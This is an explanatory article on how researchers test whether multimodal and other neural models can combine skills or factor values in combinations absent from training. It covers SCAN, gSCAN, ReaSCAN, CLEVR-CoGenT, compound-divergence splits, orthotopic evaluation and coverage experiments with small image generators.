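# Testing whether multimodal models can combine skills in ways they have not seen

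## What does it mean for a model to combine skills it has not combined before?

A multimodal model is an AI model that works with more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio, video or a robot's movements. People often ask such models to do things that need two or more abilities at once. Suppose someone photographs a worksheet that reads "56 + 14 =" and asks for the answer. To answer 70, the model has to read the digits and the plus sign and add the numbers.

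A model can be good at typed arithmetic and still do worse when the same calculations appear in an image. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave small open models two-digit calculations both as text and as images of black digits on a white background. Qwen2-7B-VL got 99.2% of the typed calculations right and 67.6% of those in images. Gemma-3-12B got 99.0% and 87.5%. The lower scores on images do not show whether the models misread the digits or made mistakes in the arithmetic, since either error can produce a wrong answer.

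No training set can include every combination of skills, so a model's usefulness depends partly on how well it handles the missing ones. Tests of unseen combinations try to measure this. They need fairly careful definitions, because both "unseen" and "combination" are ambiguous.

### Skills, tasks and factors

A skill is an ability that can be measured on its own, such as reading text in an image or adding numbers. A task is a set of questions with correct answers, used to measure skills. Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, point out that skills and tasks do not match one to one. A question determines the correct answer, but not how many skills are needed to reach it. Solving a photographed sum takes two skills, reading the numbers and adding them. Counting the red cups on a cluttered table seems to take three: finding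 cups, telling red from other colours, and keeping count.

A factor is a property that the test designer varies, such as colour or shape, and each factor takes several values. A combination is the set of skills or factor values that one test item requires together. Compositional generalisation is success on combinations absent from training, by using parts that the model learned in other combinations. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls colour, count and size "skills", although its experiments vary the values of factors.

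### How images reach a language model

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the three parts of many open multimodal models. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A small network called a projector converts each vector into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the typed question as one sequence. An audio model can use the same design, with an encoder that turns stretches of sound into vectors.

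The image encoder often comes from CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. For each batch of N image-caption pairs, training compares all N × N possible pairings and pushes the vectors of the N true pairs together and those of the mismatched pairs apart. The trained model scores how well a caption fits an image. To classify a photograph without further training, a user writes a caption for each possible label and picks the label whose caption scores highest.

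CLIP cannot answer a question in words on its own, but its image encoder is used in models that can. For example, the model in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) connects the encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model. CLIP may have trouble telling "a red cube and a blue ball" from "a blue cube and a red ball", because its training does little to teach the difference unless both captions appear in the same batch. Assigning each property to the right object is called binding, and many tests of composition are tests of binding.

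Developers usually train the parts of a multimodal model at different times. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), they typically start with a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained language model and train the connector between them. They then train the whole model on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding data for reading text in images and for counting only after two earlier stages. A model may therefore have learned arithmetic from text long before it saw an image, and this training order does not guarantee that it can do arithmetic with the numbers it later learns to read or count in images.

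*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) describes one way that models fail to combine skills. A model shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in must first recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. In the text-only language models they examined, early layers do much of the recalling, at the position of the name. Three models of the LLaVA family identified what was pictured only in middle to late layers, after the layers that retrieve the fact. Eleven of the 14 models tested recalled facts less well from images than from text, even after the researchers excluded every image that a model had misidentified. LLaVA-MORE-8B's accuracy was 41% from text and 23% from images. Copying the early-layer outputs of the text-only model into the LLaVA models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, against 16% when the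 copies went to random positions, which is decent evidence that late recognition is part of the cause.

Some models avoid this failure. Two Gemma 3 models, which were trained on images from the beginning, showed no drop in performance, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better from images than its language model did from text. However, training on images from the start requires far more image-text data and can make early training unstable.

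A skill can also fail to transfer from images to text. In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) asked models to count rectangles and trapeziums, either in a picture or from the program code that draws it. Qwen 2.5 VL and Pixtral did far better with the picture. Given only the code, they did no better than the corresponding language models without visual training. The results of these experiments explain how skills can end up disconnected, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in the best current systems, because all the models tested are now at least a generation old.

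### Where the question comes from

The worry is much older than multimodal models. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, described what they called systematicity, which means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might understand only one of them, because each entry is independent of the rest. They concluded that thoughts are built from reusable parts, and that the neural networks of the day, which learned from how often things occurred together, gave no reason to expect systematicity. They thought it held for perception as well. An animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one where the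 triangle is larger. They allowed exceptions such as idioms, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is not much help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this with SCAN, a dataset of 20,910 commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a command word by word, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. They then used a training set that contained "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of longer command. The best network got only 1.2% of the longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice", right.

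Others disputed what SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) was a direct reply, arguing that the dataset does not necessarily test strong generalisation, and *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) shifted attention to new arrangements of familiar words. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, thought that some of the disagreement came from people meaning different things by "compositional". They separated five properties:

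- Systematicity is the recombination of known parts and rules. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat".
- Productivity is success on sequences longer than any in training.
- Substitutivity means that swapping in a synonym leaves the result unchanged.
- Localism concerns whether a model works out the small parts of an expression before the larger whole.
- Overgeneralisation is a tendency to apply a rule even to its exceptions, as children do when they say "goed".

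The photographed sum tests systematicity. Hupkes and colleagues also point out that composition has no definite meaning until someone specifies the parts and the rules, which matters for every test of systematicity. A system that treated every whole sentence as a single part would still formally count as compositional.

### What exactly is new?

A test item can be new in several ways. One is to be a held-out combination, which is absent from training even though each of its parts appears there. For example, if the training images show red cubes, blue cubes and red balls, and the captions name only a colour and a shape, a blue ball is a held-out combination.

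| What is new | Test item |
|---|---|
| The example | A red cube in a different photograph |
| The combination | A blue ball |
| A value | A green ball |
| The rule for combining | "A ball the same colour as the cube" |

The blue ball is a fair test of composition because training supplied everything needed to get it right. The green ball may not be, because "green" is an unknown word if the color never appeared in training. Numerical values outside the training range are an intermediate case, since a model could in principle extend a pattern it learned. Sethi and colleagues separated unseen combinations from out-of-range values when they trained small diffusion models (image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step) to draw circles of a given size at a given position. After training on 75% of the combinations, the models got the size right in 99.7% of images for unseen combinations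 of familiar values. When the requested size was outside the training range, that fell to 21.8%, a difference that a single score for "new" requests would have hidden.

Length is hard to classify. Lake and Baroni also trained networks on commands that needed at most 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 or more, where the best accuracy was 20.8%. The rules were all familiar, and the networks only had to produce longer outputs. One could treat this as a new value of a factor, length, or as a more demanding use of familiar rules. Hupkes and colleagues classify it separately as productivity, which seems safest.

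Suppose a model's training included counting questions and pictures of red cups, but never the two together. Whether asking it to count red cups tests a new combination of skills depends on the picture and on the earlier questions. If every cup in the picture is red, the model can ignore the colour and count cups. If some are blue, it has to select the red ones before it counts. A model that had practised on questions like "how many green chairs?" would be applying a known procedure to a new combination of values. For a model that had only ever counted all the objects of one kind, selecting first would arguably be a new rule. Sethi and colleagues also tested unseen pairings of colour and count, but their generator received one colour and one number and did not have to select anything, so success would not show whether a model can count the red cups in a mixed picture.

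It can be just as uncertain which separate skills a task combines. Ontalvilla and colleagues treat counting objects in a photograph as two skills, finding the objects and then counting words in a list. Yet Molmo-7B, an open model from 2024, gave the right count for 56.6% of their photographs and for only 38.1% of the same items when it received the correct list of objects as text. A model that counted by first making a list should not do worse when given a correct one. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that Molmo may have learned to count in images directly, which would make the task closer to one skill than two for this model. They also found mathematics problems in images among Molmo's training data, so solving a photographed sum was not a new combination for Molmo. Whether an item tests composition therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the item.

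### Recall, familiarity and composition

"Seen before" can mean three things. The model may have seen this worksheet, or a near copy, together with its answer, so it can recall the 70. It may have seen many other photographed sums, so the combination is familiar although the item is new. Or it may have seen typed sums and photographed street signs but never a photographed sum, in which case a right answer is evidence of composition. The right answer is 70 in all three cases, so it does not show which one applies. Sethi and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks for image generators with unknown training data, because the scores do not distinguish generalisation from the retrieval of familiar patterns.

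None of these has a clear boundary. If the training data contained the same worksheet with 57 in place of 56, it is not obvious whether the test item is a near copy or a familiar combination. Familiarity is also a matter of degree. When Lake and Baroni added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones reached 38.3% with eight such commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32, with no natural point at which "jump" stopped being new.

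Partial overlap between training and test data also makes it harder to say whether a combination is new. In one random split of SCAN, only 2% of the commands were in training, and the network still got about 54% of the others right. This took less composition than it might seem, because most SCAN commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after", and every shorter command in the test set had already occurred in training, about eight times on average. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) measures this kind of overlap directly. Each of its robot tasks is a set of three factor values, and a held-out task can contain from zero to three pairs of values that occurred together in training. With the amount of training data fixed, success generally rose with the number of familiar pairs.

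A model can also combine a skill with others in some commands but fail in similar ones. Lake and Baroni repeated their "jump" experiment with "turn left" as the command that appeared only by itself, and this time the best network reached 90.3%. This is probably because the action of turning left appeared throughout the training data as part of commands such as "walk left". They also found that one trained network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

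## How is a set of held-out combinations built?

A test of unseen combinations is easiest to trust when the people running it also control the training data. They usually list the factors and the values each can take, then lay out every combination in a grid. They remove some cells from training and keep them for the test. Each value must still appear somewhere in training, and the rule that links input to answer must stay the same, so that "red" means the same thing in the test as it did in training.

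Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, write the central condition as

$$\mathrm{supp}[P_{train}(G)] \cap \mathrm{supp}[P_{test}(G)] = \emptyset$$

G is the set of factors that matter for the answer. The support of a distribution is the set of combinations that can occur in it, so the condition means that no combination of these factors may occur in both training and test. Factors outside G may repeat freely. One of their datasets, Shapes3D, contains computer-drawn pictures of an object in a coloured room. If the task is to name the object's size, shape and colour, a small blue cube is a valid test item only if training had no small blue cubes, whatever the colour of the floor. A designer who added floor colour to G could count a familiar small blue cube on a new floor as an unseen combination, which would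 be a much weaker test.

### A grid of four shapes and eight colours

Suppose each picture shows one object, which has one of four shapes and one of eight colours. That gives 32 pairs, and suppose that the pairs in each set are equally common. The designer holds out eight of them:

| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow | Purple | Orange | Grey | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | test | test | | | | | | |
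| Ball | | | test | test | | | | |
| Cylinder | | | | | test | test | | |
| Cone | | | | | | | test | test |

Each shape is missing two colours in training, and each colour is missing one shape. Cones make up a quarter of both the training pairs (6 of 24) and the test pairs (2 of 8), and brown makes up an eighth of both (3 of 24 and 1 of 8). Every other shape and colour also appears in the same proportion in training and test, although the two sets have no pair in common. If a model does worse on the test pairs, a shortage of cones or brown objects in training cannot be the reason. Some pairs might be harder to see than others, but the designer can check this by shifting the held-out cells two columns at a time, which gives four versions of the grid and puts every pair in the test once.

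A careless designer might instead hold out the cylinders and cones in purple, orange, grey and brown. This also removes eight pairs and leaves every shape and colour in training. But cones make up a sixth of the training pairs and half of the test pairs, and the test has no cubes or red objects. A model that had learned cones poorly because it saw few of them would get a low score that had little to do with its ability to combine shapes and colours.

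Holding out all eight cones would be even worse. The formal condition would hold, because training and test would share no pair, but "cone" would never appear in training, like the green of the green ball in the previous section. A split therefore has to pass the check on single values as well as the formal condition.

### How different are training and test?

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a way to put numbers on these differences. They call the basic parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. A good split has nearly the same distribution of atoms in training and test, and distributions of compounds that differ as much as possible. To compare two distributions they use the Chernoff coefficient,

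$$C_\alpha = \sum_k q_k^{1-\alpha}\, p_k^{\alpha}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of part or combination k in training and $q_k$ is its share in the test. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Atom divergence and compound divergence are then

$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5} \qquad\qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}$$

with $D_A$ computed on the atoms and $D_C$ on the compounds.

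In the example the atoms are the 12 single values. Each picture contributes one shape and one colour, so each shape makes up 1/8 of all atoms and each colour 1/16, in training and test alike. The coefficient is therefore 4 × 1/8 + 8 × 1/16 = 1, and the atom divergence is 0. The compounds are the 32 pairs. For each pair either $p_k$ or $q_k$ is zero, so every term in the sum vanishes and the compound divergence is 1. The same calculation for the other splits gives:

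| Held out for the test | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours of each shape | 0 | 1 |
| Cylinders and cones in four colours | 0.42 | 1 |
| All cones | 0.50 | 1 |
| A random sample of pictures of all pairs | 0 | 0 |

Atom divergence reveals the problem with the careless split, which compound divergence alone would not. However, atom divergence is nearly the same whether a split makes cones rare or removes them altogether.

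Compound divergence uses α = 0.1 so that it depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and less on how often. If 1% of the training pictures showed the eight held-out pairs by mistake, the compound divergence would fall from 1 to 0.37. With α = 0.5 it would fall only to 0.90, and the leak would look harmless.

Keysers and colleagues developed the measure for text. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, many about films, which the model has to turn into database queries. The atoms are the rules that generated the questions and queries. Compounds in such data overlap in complicated ways, so simply crossing out cells won't work. Instead, an algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, choosing whichever keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. The resulting splits have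 a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

Keysers and colleagues trained three small networks, which answered more than 97% of the questions correctly on a random split and 15% to 19% on the high-divergence splits. On a series of splits in between, accuracy fell fairly steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%. This is good evidence that compound divergence captures something that was hard for these networks, which had no pretraining.

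Researchers usually choose settings such as the learning rate by trying several and keeping the best. If they try them on examples from the held-out combinations, information about the test leaks into the model through the settings. Keysers and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on a random split.

### CLEVR-CoGenT

*CLEVR* (2016) introduced one of the earliest tests of this kind with pictures, CLEVR-CoGenT, along with a larger dataset of questions about computer-drawn scenes. The scenes contain cubes, cylinders and spheres in eight colours. In condition A, every cube is yellow, brown, blue or grey, and every cylinder is red, cyan, green or purple. In condition B, the cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both conditions. A model trains on condition A and then answers questions about both.

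A network that could focus on parts of the image named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in condition A and 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed, which suggests that the new pairs caused the drop. On questions about whether cubes and cylinders were metal or rubber, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other networks' accuracy did not fall at all. Because the networks had learned that cubes are never red, shape seems to have influenced their answers about colour but not about material.

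*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) objects that if a model never sees a red cube, nothing in training pushes it to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. Condition A rules out the crudest version of this mistake, in which "red" just means "cylinder", because it contains both red and green cylinders. But it is also consistent with a rule that applies "red" only to cylinders and spheres, and nothing in training favours the simpler rule that "red" refers to colour alone. Given about 10,000 questions on about 1,000 images from condition B, the model in that paper learned the new pairs, and learned them better than the baselines given the same data.

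A later model, described in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018), scored 97.35% in CoGenT's condition A and 83.50% in condition B without any training on B. This drop is much smaller than the fall from 85% to 51%, but the scores cover all kinds of questions, including those about spheres. Eight of the 16 shape-colour pairs in condition B involve spheres, and all eight also occur in condition A. Condition B as a whole therefore does not meet the formal condition, and only the questions that depend on its cubes and cylinders test new pairs.

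### gSCAN and its revision

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) extends SCAN, the dataset of commands from the previous section, by pairing each command with a small grid of objects that vary in colour, shape and size. In the new dataset, gSCAN, a model receives the grid and a command such as "walk to the red square cautiously", and has to produce the right series of moves. The model gets the grid as a table of symbols, not as an image, so its mistakes cannot come from misreading an image.

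A combination can be new in the wording of a command or in the object the command refers to, and gSCAN tests both. For the first test, the phrase "yellow square" never occurs in the training commands. For the second, no training command has a red square as its target. A standard network scored 97.7% on a random split, 55.0% on yellow squares and 23.5% on red squares. When the target lay to the south-west, a direction absent from training, it got nothing right. The yellow-square result is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 39 points, so a single run would have been weak evidence. Most of the tests use the same training set, so a researcher can train one model and test it on several kinds of novelty.

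Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*, then found that many of the gSCAN test items do not need the combination they are supposed to test. Only 62.7% of the yellow-square items require both the colour and the shape. In 25.2% the colour is enough, because the grid has no other yellow object that could be the target, and in 10.6% the shape is enough. For red squares, 62.5% of the items need both. They found other faults too:

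- The order of the words makes no difference. Someone could shuffle "walk to the red square cautiously" and still know what to do.
- Longer descriptions come with more objects in the grid, so the chance of a lucky guess depends on the command.
- Most of the other objects are irrelevant. Their colours, shapes and sizes could change without affecting the answer, as long as no second object fits the description.

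ReaSCAN is designed to fix these faults. Its commands can contain clauses like "that is in the same row as a blue cylinder", where swapping two descriptions changes the target. The other objects are also chosen to partly match the target. If the target is a yellow square, the grid contains squares of other colours and yellow objects of other shapes, so a model that ignores either word will often go to the wrong place.

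These wrong options strongly affect scores. On a random split of commands with two such clauses, the standard network scored 52.8% with the chosen objects and 89.8% when Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones. The combinations of words were equally familiar in both cases, so a large part of the success with random objects must have come from items that could be solved without using the whole command.

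A stronger network, which represents the objects and their relations as a graph, got 99.0% on a random split of ReaSCAN. It got 92.3% when the phrase "yellow square" was new and 42.1% when red squares had never been targets. It had seen many red squares in the background during training, but seeing a combination evidently does not prepare a network as well as having to act on it.

ReaSCAN also has a disputed test. Its training commands include some with two clauses joined by "and", such as an object that is in one row *and* in one column. The test commands nest one clause inside the other, and the graph network scored 22.1% on them. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) argues that this test is unfair because the training data do not contain enough information to settle how a nested command should be interpreted. With a different training set, fairly simple transformers could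 handle deeper commands than they had seen. As with the red cubes, the objection is that keeping the rule fixed between training and test is not enough if the training data fit several rules equally well.

The low scores from 2020 and 2021 also reflect the networks used at the time. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* that a general-purpose transformer whose representations of the words and the grid could influence each other did well on most of the gSCAN tests.

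### How much does a test item share with training?

In a two-factor grid, a held-out pair always shares one value with each of its nearest neighbours in training. For example, a held-out red cube shares its colour with a red ball and its shape with a blue cube. With three or more factors, two tests can both meet the formal condition but differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose the factors are size, shape and colour, and the test item is a small blue cube. In the easier test, the training data includes small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes, so only the full combination is missing. In the harder test, the training data includes small objects, blue objects and cubes, but no object with two of these properties.

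Camposampiero and colleagues describe the difference with a similarity index, c. Each test combination shares some number of values with the training combination most like it, and c is the lowest such number that the test allows. With I factors, c = I means that no test combination is new, and c = 0 means that some test combinations share no value with anything in training. Tests of composition lie between c = 1 and c = I − 1. Earlier studies used the same name for tests at both ends of this range, so their results are hard to compare.

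The test at c = 1 is harder because the model can rely less on memorised chunks. A model might represent "small cube" as a single unit and colour separately. At c = 2 this is enough to handle the small blue cube, since the model has seen small cubes in other colours. At c = 1 it has never seen a small cube, so it has no such unit and must handle size, shape and colour independently to succeed.

To build a test for a chosen c, Camposampiero and colleagues use what they call orthotopic evaluation, after the word for a box in many dimensions. It works like this:

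1. For each factor, set a threshold that marks some of the values as reserved.
2. List every group of c + 1 factors.
3. For each group, remove from training all items whose values on all of those factors are reserved.
4. Use the removed items as the test set.

A training item can have at most c reserved values. If small, blue and cube are reserved, then with c = 1 training may include a small red ball but not a small blue ball or a small red cube. With c = 2 it may include all three, and only the small blue cube is missing. The thresholds are set to keep about 60% of the data for training at every level, so the harder tests are not harder just because the model had less to learn from.

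An alternative is to take the factors two at a time, hold out some combinations of that pair, and train a new model for each pair. Six factors make 15 pairs and so require 15 training runs, and the number grows with the square of the number of factors. The orthotopic method removes the reserved combinations of all the pairs at once, so each model needs only one run, but it removes about 40% of the data instead of 10%. Scores were 11.6 points lower on average than with the pairwise method, although the ranking of the types of model was much the same. A single overall score also doesn't show which factors are hard to recombine. The pairwise runs showed that models had trouble recombining shape and size in every dataset that varied both.

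Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets, over 3,600 of them for the pairwise comparison. Each classifier had to name the value of every relevant factor and got no credit unless all were right. The results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network from 2015, are fairly typical:

| Dataset (number of factors) | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
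| I-RAVEN, simple flat shapes (3) | 28.1% | 41.5% | | | |
| Cars3D, drawn cars (3) | 39.2% | 51.5% | | | |
| dSprites, white shapes on black (4) | 24.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% | | |
| CLEVR, drawn solids (4) | 34.1% | 56.0% | 81.3% | | |
| Shapes3D, an object in a room (5) | 86.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% | |
| MPI3D, photographs of real objects (6) | 45.5% | 51.5% | 94.9% | 56.5% | 95.1% |

The same networks scored at least 91% on new images of familiar combinations. Essentially every model scored zero at c = 0, where the test includes values that never occurred in training.

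Scores mostly rise with c, but on MPI3D, ResNet-50 falls from 94.9% at c = 3 to 56.5% at c = 4, and the other networks that trained successfully show a similar dip. This may be because each level has its own thresholds, which put different values in the test. Some averages also include failed training runs. A small ConvNeXt, a newer kind of image network, scored 0% on MPI3D at c = 2 and c = 3, but it also scored 0% on its training data, so those zeros are not evidence about composition.

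The method has the same flaw as the careless split of shapes and colours, because reserved values are rarer in training than in the test. With two factors, it can even produce that same split, if cylinders, cones and the last four colours are the reserved values. The flaw probably lowers the scores somewhat at every level, but it does not seem to explain why c = 1 is the hardest. In an idealised grid of three factors with many equally common values and 40% of the cells held out, the mismatch in single values (the atom divergence) is smaller at c = 1, about 0.14, than at c = 2, about 0.25.

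The reserved values also lie at one end of each range. This does not matter for colours, but for sizes it means that the test consists largely of big objects. A model that can fill in gaps between familiar combinations might do better if the held-out region were in the middle of the grid.

Pretraining on ordinary photographs generally made the results worse, and training for up to 240 times as many steps did not help. Giving each factor its own network beat the best ordinary type of model by 21 points on average, but it makes the model several times larger. A smaller version, in which only the first layer is separate for each factor, beat an ordinary ResNet-18 by 23 points on average at c = 1 and was at most 16% larger. So the images contained the information needed for many of these combinations, but the ordinary networks did not learn to use it separately for each factor. None of these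 classifiers is a large multimodal model, so the scores are weak evidence of how one would do on the same grid.

### Can skills form a grid?

Colours and shapes suit a grid because a programmer can set them exactly. Size is harder to fit because "small" is relative in gSCAN and ReaSCAN, so the same square can be the small one in one scene and the big one in another. Ruis and colleagues tested this by calling circles of a certain size only "the circle" or "the large circle" in training, then "the small circle" in the test. Their standard network scored 35.0%. The held-out combination here is a word and an absolute size, which should not be difficult for a model that treats "small" as a comparison.

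Reading and counting do not have values in this sense, so one option is to treat a skill as an operation. *CLEVR* pairs each question with a short program built from functions such as selecting objects by colour, finding what is to the left of something, counting a set and comparing two numbers. A combination of skills is then a combination of functions in one program. A designer could hold out all programs that select objects by colour and then count them, while training still included programs that count objects selected by shape and programs that select an object by colour to ask about its material. CLEVR-CoGenT held out only combinations of colour and shape, but the programs would make this kind of split straightforward.

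Keysers and colleagues also define atoms as rules rather than words, and they recommend using few atoms, each of which works the same way wherever it occurs. That standard is hard for skills to meet. Counting cups on a crowded table may be a different ability from counting words in a list, as the Molmo results in the previous section suggested. If so, a skills table with a single row labelled "counting" treats two skills as one.

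For skills that come from different kinds of input, a small grid might look like this:

| Where the number comes from | Add 7 | Double it | Say if it is above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in a photograph | test | | |
| Objects to count | | test | |
| A spoken number | | | test |

Each source of numbers and each operation still appears in two of the six training cells, so the frequencies match as they did for shapes and colours. The designer would also have to use the same numbers in every source. If the photographs contained numbers up to 99 but the scenes never had more than ten objects, a failure to double a count could not be compared with a failure to add to a photographed number. The comparison with 20 would also be trivial for scenes, since the answer would always be no.

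An item can also need fewer skills than its wording suggests. *CLEVR* gives the example "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene in which both cubes are brown, so a model can answer correctly without finding the cylinder. Because each question has a program, a computer can remove steps one at a time and check whether the answer stays the same. On questions about an object's properties, accuracy fell as the number of necessary steps rose, but had no clear relation to the number of steps in the full program. A grid that classified these questions by their wording would have put many of them in the wrong cell. Everyday photographs don't come with such programs, so a person has to judge which skills each question needs.

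Recorded data raise a further problem because researchers can't produce missing combinations on demand. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses kitchen videos labeled with 97 kinds of action and 300 kinds of object, which make 29,100 possible pairs. Many of these pairs never happen in a kitchen, so the paper applies the divergence measures to the existing videos and looks for a split with an atom divergence below 0.02 and a compound divergence above 0.6.

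For text that people wrote, even the limit on atom divergence can be too strict. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) only requires that every atom occurs at least once in training. Almost any dataset can meet this requirement, but a model may not learn much from a single example, so its mistakes could come from a rare atom rather than a new combination. A compound divergence of 0.6 also allows some pairs to occur in both training and test. A score on the kitchen videos can therefore mix new pairs with familiar ones, and reporting the two separately would be more informative.

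## How much does success depend on which combinations were in training?

Test designers have to choose the coverage, which is the share of all possible combinations that appear in training. A model trained on three quarters of the pairs of shapes and colours may handle the rest easily, while the same model trained on a quarter of them may fail. To measure the effect of coverage, researchers train models from scratch at several levels of it.

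### The Visual Generative Lab

Sethi and colleagues built the Visual Generative Lab to do this with image generators. Its pictures are 64 pixels wide and show objects that vary in size, position, rotation, count, colour and shape. The generators are diffusion models with about 22 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They receive the requested values directly as numbers or labels, so failures cannot come from errors in interpreting a text prompt.

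For each pair of factors, the requests fall into four categories:

| Category | What the request contains |
|---|---|
| A | A combination from training |
| B | Familiar values in a combination absent from training |
| C | One value outside the training range |
| D | Two values outside the training range |

Only category B tests compositional generalisation. A program scores the pictures with fixed rules. A position passes if the object's centre is within 2 pixels of the right place, a rotation if it is within 5 degrees, and a size if the area is within about 10%. The count has to match exactly. These rules give correct drawings 100%, so a low score is due to the generator's drawing rather than the scoring.

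The models scored at least 99% in category A. In category B the results depended heavily on the pair and on coverage. Each entry below is the average accuracy of six training runs, with the standard deviation:

| Pair | Skill scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour + count | Count | 38.2 ± 42.2 | 37.7 ± 3.5 | 97.4 ± 6.5 |
| Position + size | Size | 46.3 ± 8.8 | 96.0 ± 3.9 | 99.7 ± 0.6 |
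| Position + shape | Shape | 12.9 ± 8.0 | 54.6 ± 18.4 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Shape + count | Shape | 13.3 ± 11.4 | 13.7 ± 10.6 | 10.0 ± 14.2 |
| Shape + count | Count | 69.6 ± 17.8 | 83.7 ± 15.4 | 46.4 ± 27.4 |

Count accuracy for colour plus count rose from 38.2% to 97.4%, and all of the improvement came after 50% coverage. The six runs at 25% coverage had an average of 38.2 and a standard deviation of 42.2, which is possible only if at least one run scored above 75, so the same training data produced both good and bad models.

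In this comparison, higher coverage also meant more pictures and longer training, because each training combination came with the same number of pictures. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of coverage. Actual coverage could also be higher than the stated percentage, because Sethi and colleagues added combinations to include any value that the random draw had left out. With eight colours and three counts, for example, "25%" coverage must include at least 8 of the 24 pairs, or a third.

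Shape plus count was the only pair where neither skill improved. It has just 12 combinations, and after the additions the nominal 25% and 50% training sets contained six and seven of them, so the first two columns give results for almost the same training set. The objects also stand in a row with gaps of only 2 or 3 pixels, and in 79% of the samples at 75% coverage, neighbours touched and merged. A merged blob matches no shape, so it fails even if the objects in it would have passed separately. The 10% for shape is therefore weak evidence that the models could not draw familiar shapes in new numbers, although the same models kept the objects apart for every combination they had trained on.

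Sethi and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on colour plus shape, in which they fixed the total number of pictures at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 and varied only how many combinations shared them. Higher coverage raised accuracy at every total, even though each combination then got fewer pictures. Adding pictures at the same coverage gave no consistent gain. They also varied the size of the grid. With about 15,000 pictures each time, and counting a sample only if both colour and shape were right, the results included:

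| Shapes × colours | Coverage | Training combinations | Colours per shape | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 25% | 8 | 2 | 38.4 ± 38.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 25% | 16 | 2 | 42.0 ± 25.2 |
| 4 × 16 | 25% | 16 | 4 | 59.1 ± 1.9 |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 32 | 4 | 100.0 (one run) |
| 4 × 8 | 50% | 16 | 4 | 89.6 ± 18.0 |
| 4 × 8 | 75% | 24 | 6 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

With the same 25% coverage, accuracy ranged from 38% to 100%. In the smallest grid, eight training pairs have to cover eight colours, so each colour appears with only one shape and the pictures contain little to distinguish colour from shape. Accuracy was 100% in every setting where shapes appeared in an average of six or more colours. The number of colours per shape and the total number of combinations both predicted accuracy somewhat better than coverage did, but 12 settings are too few to tell which of the two predicts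 it better.

### When one skill leaves its range

In categories C and D, a model that had learned each skill independently would fail only on the skill that was out of range, and this mostly happened. Position stayed at 100% when size was outside the training range, and colour stayed at 100% regardless of the results on the other skills.

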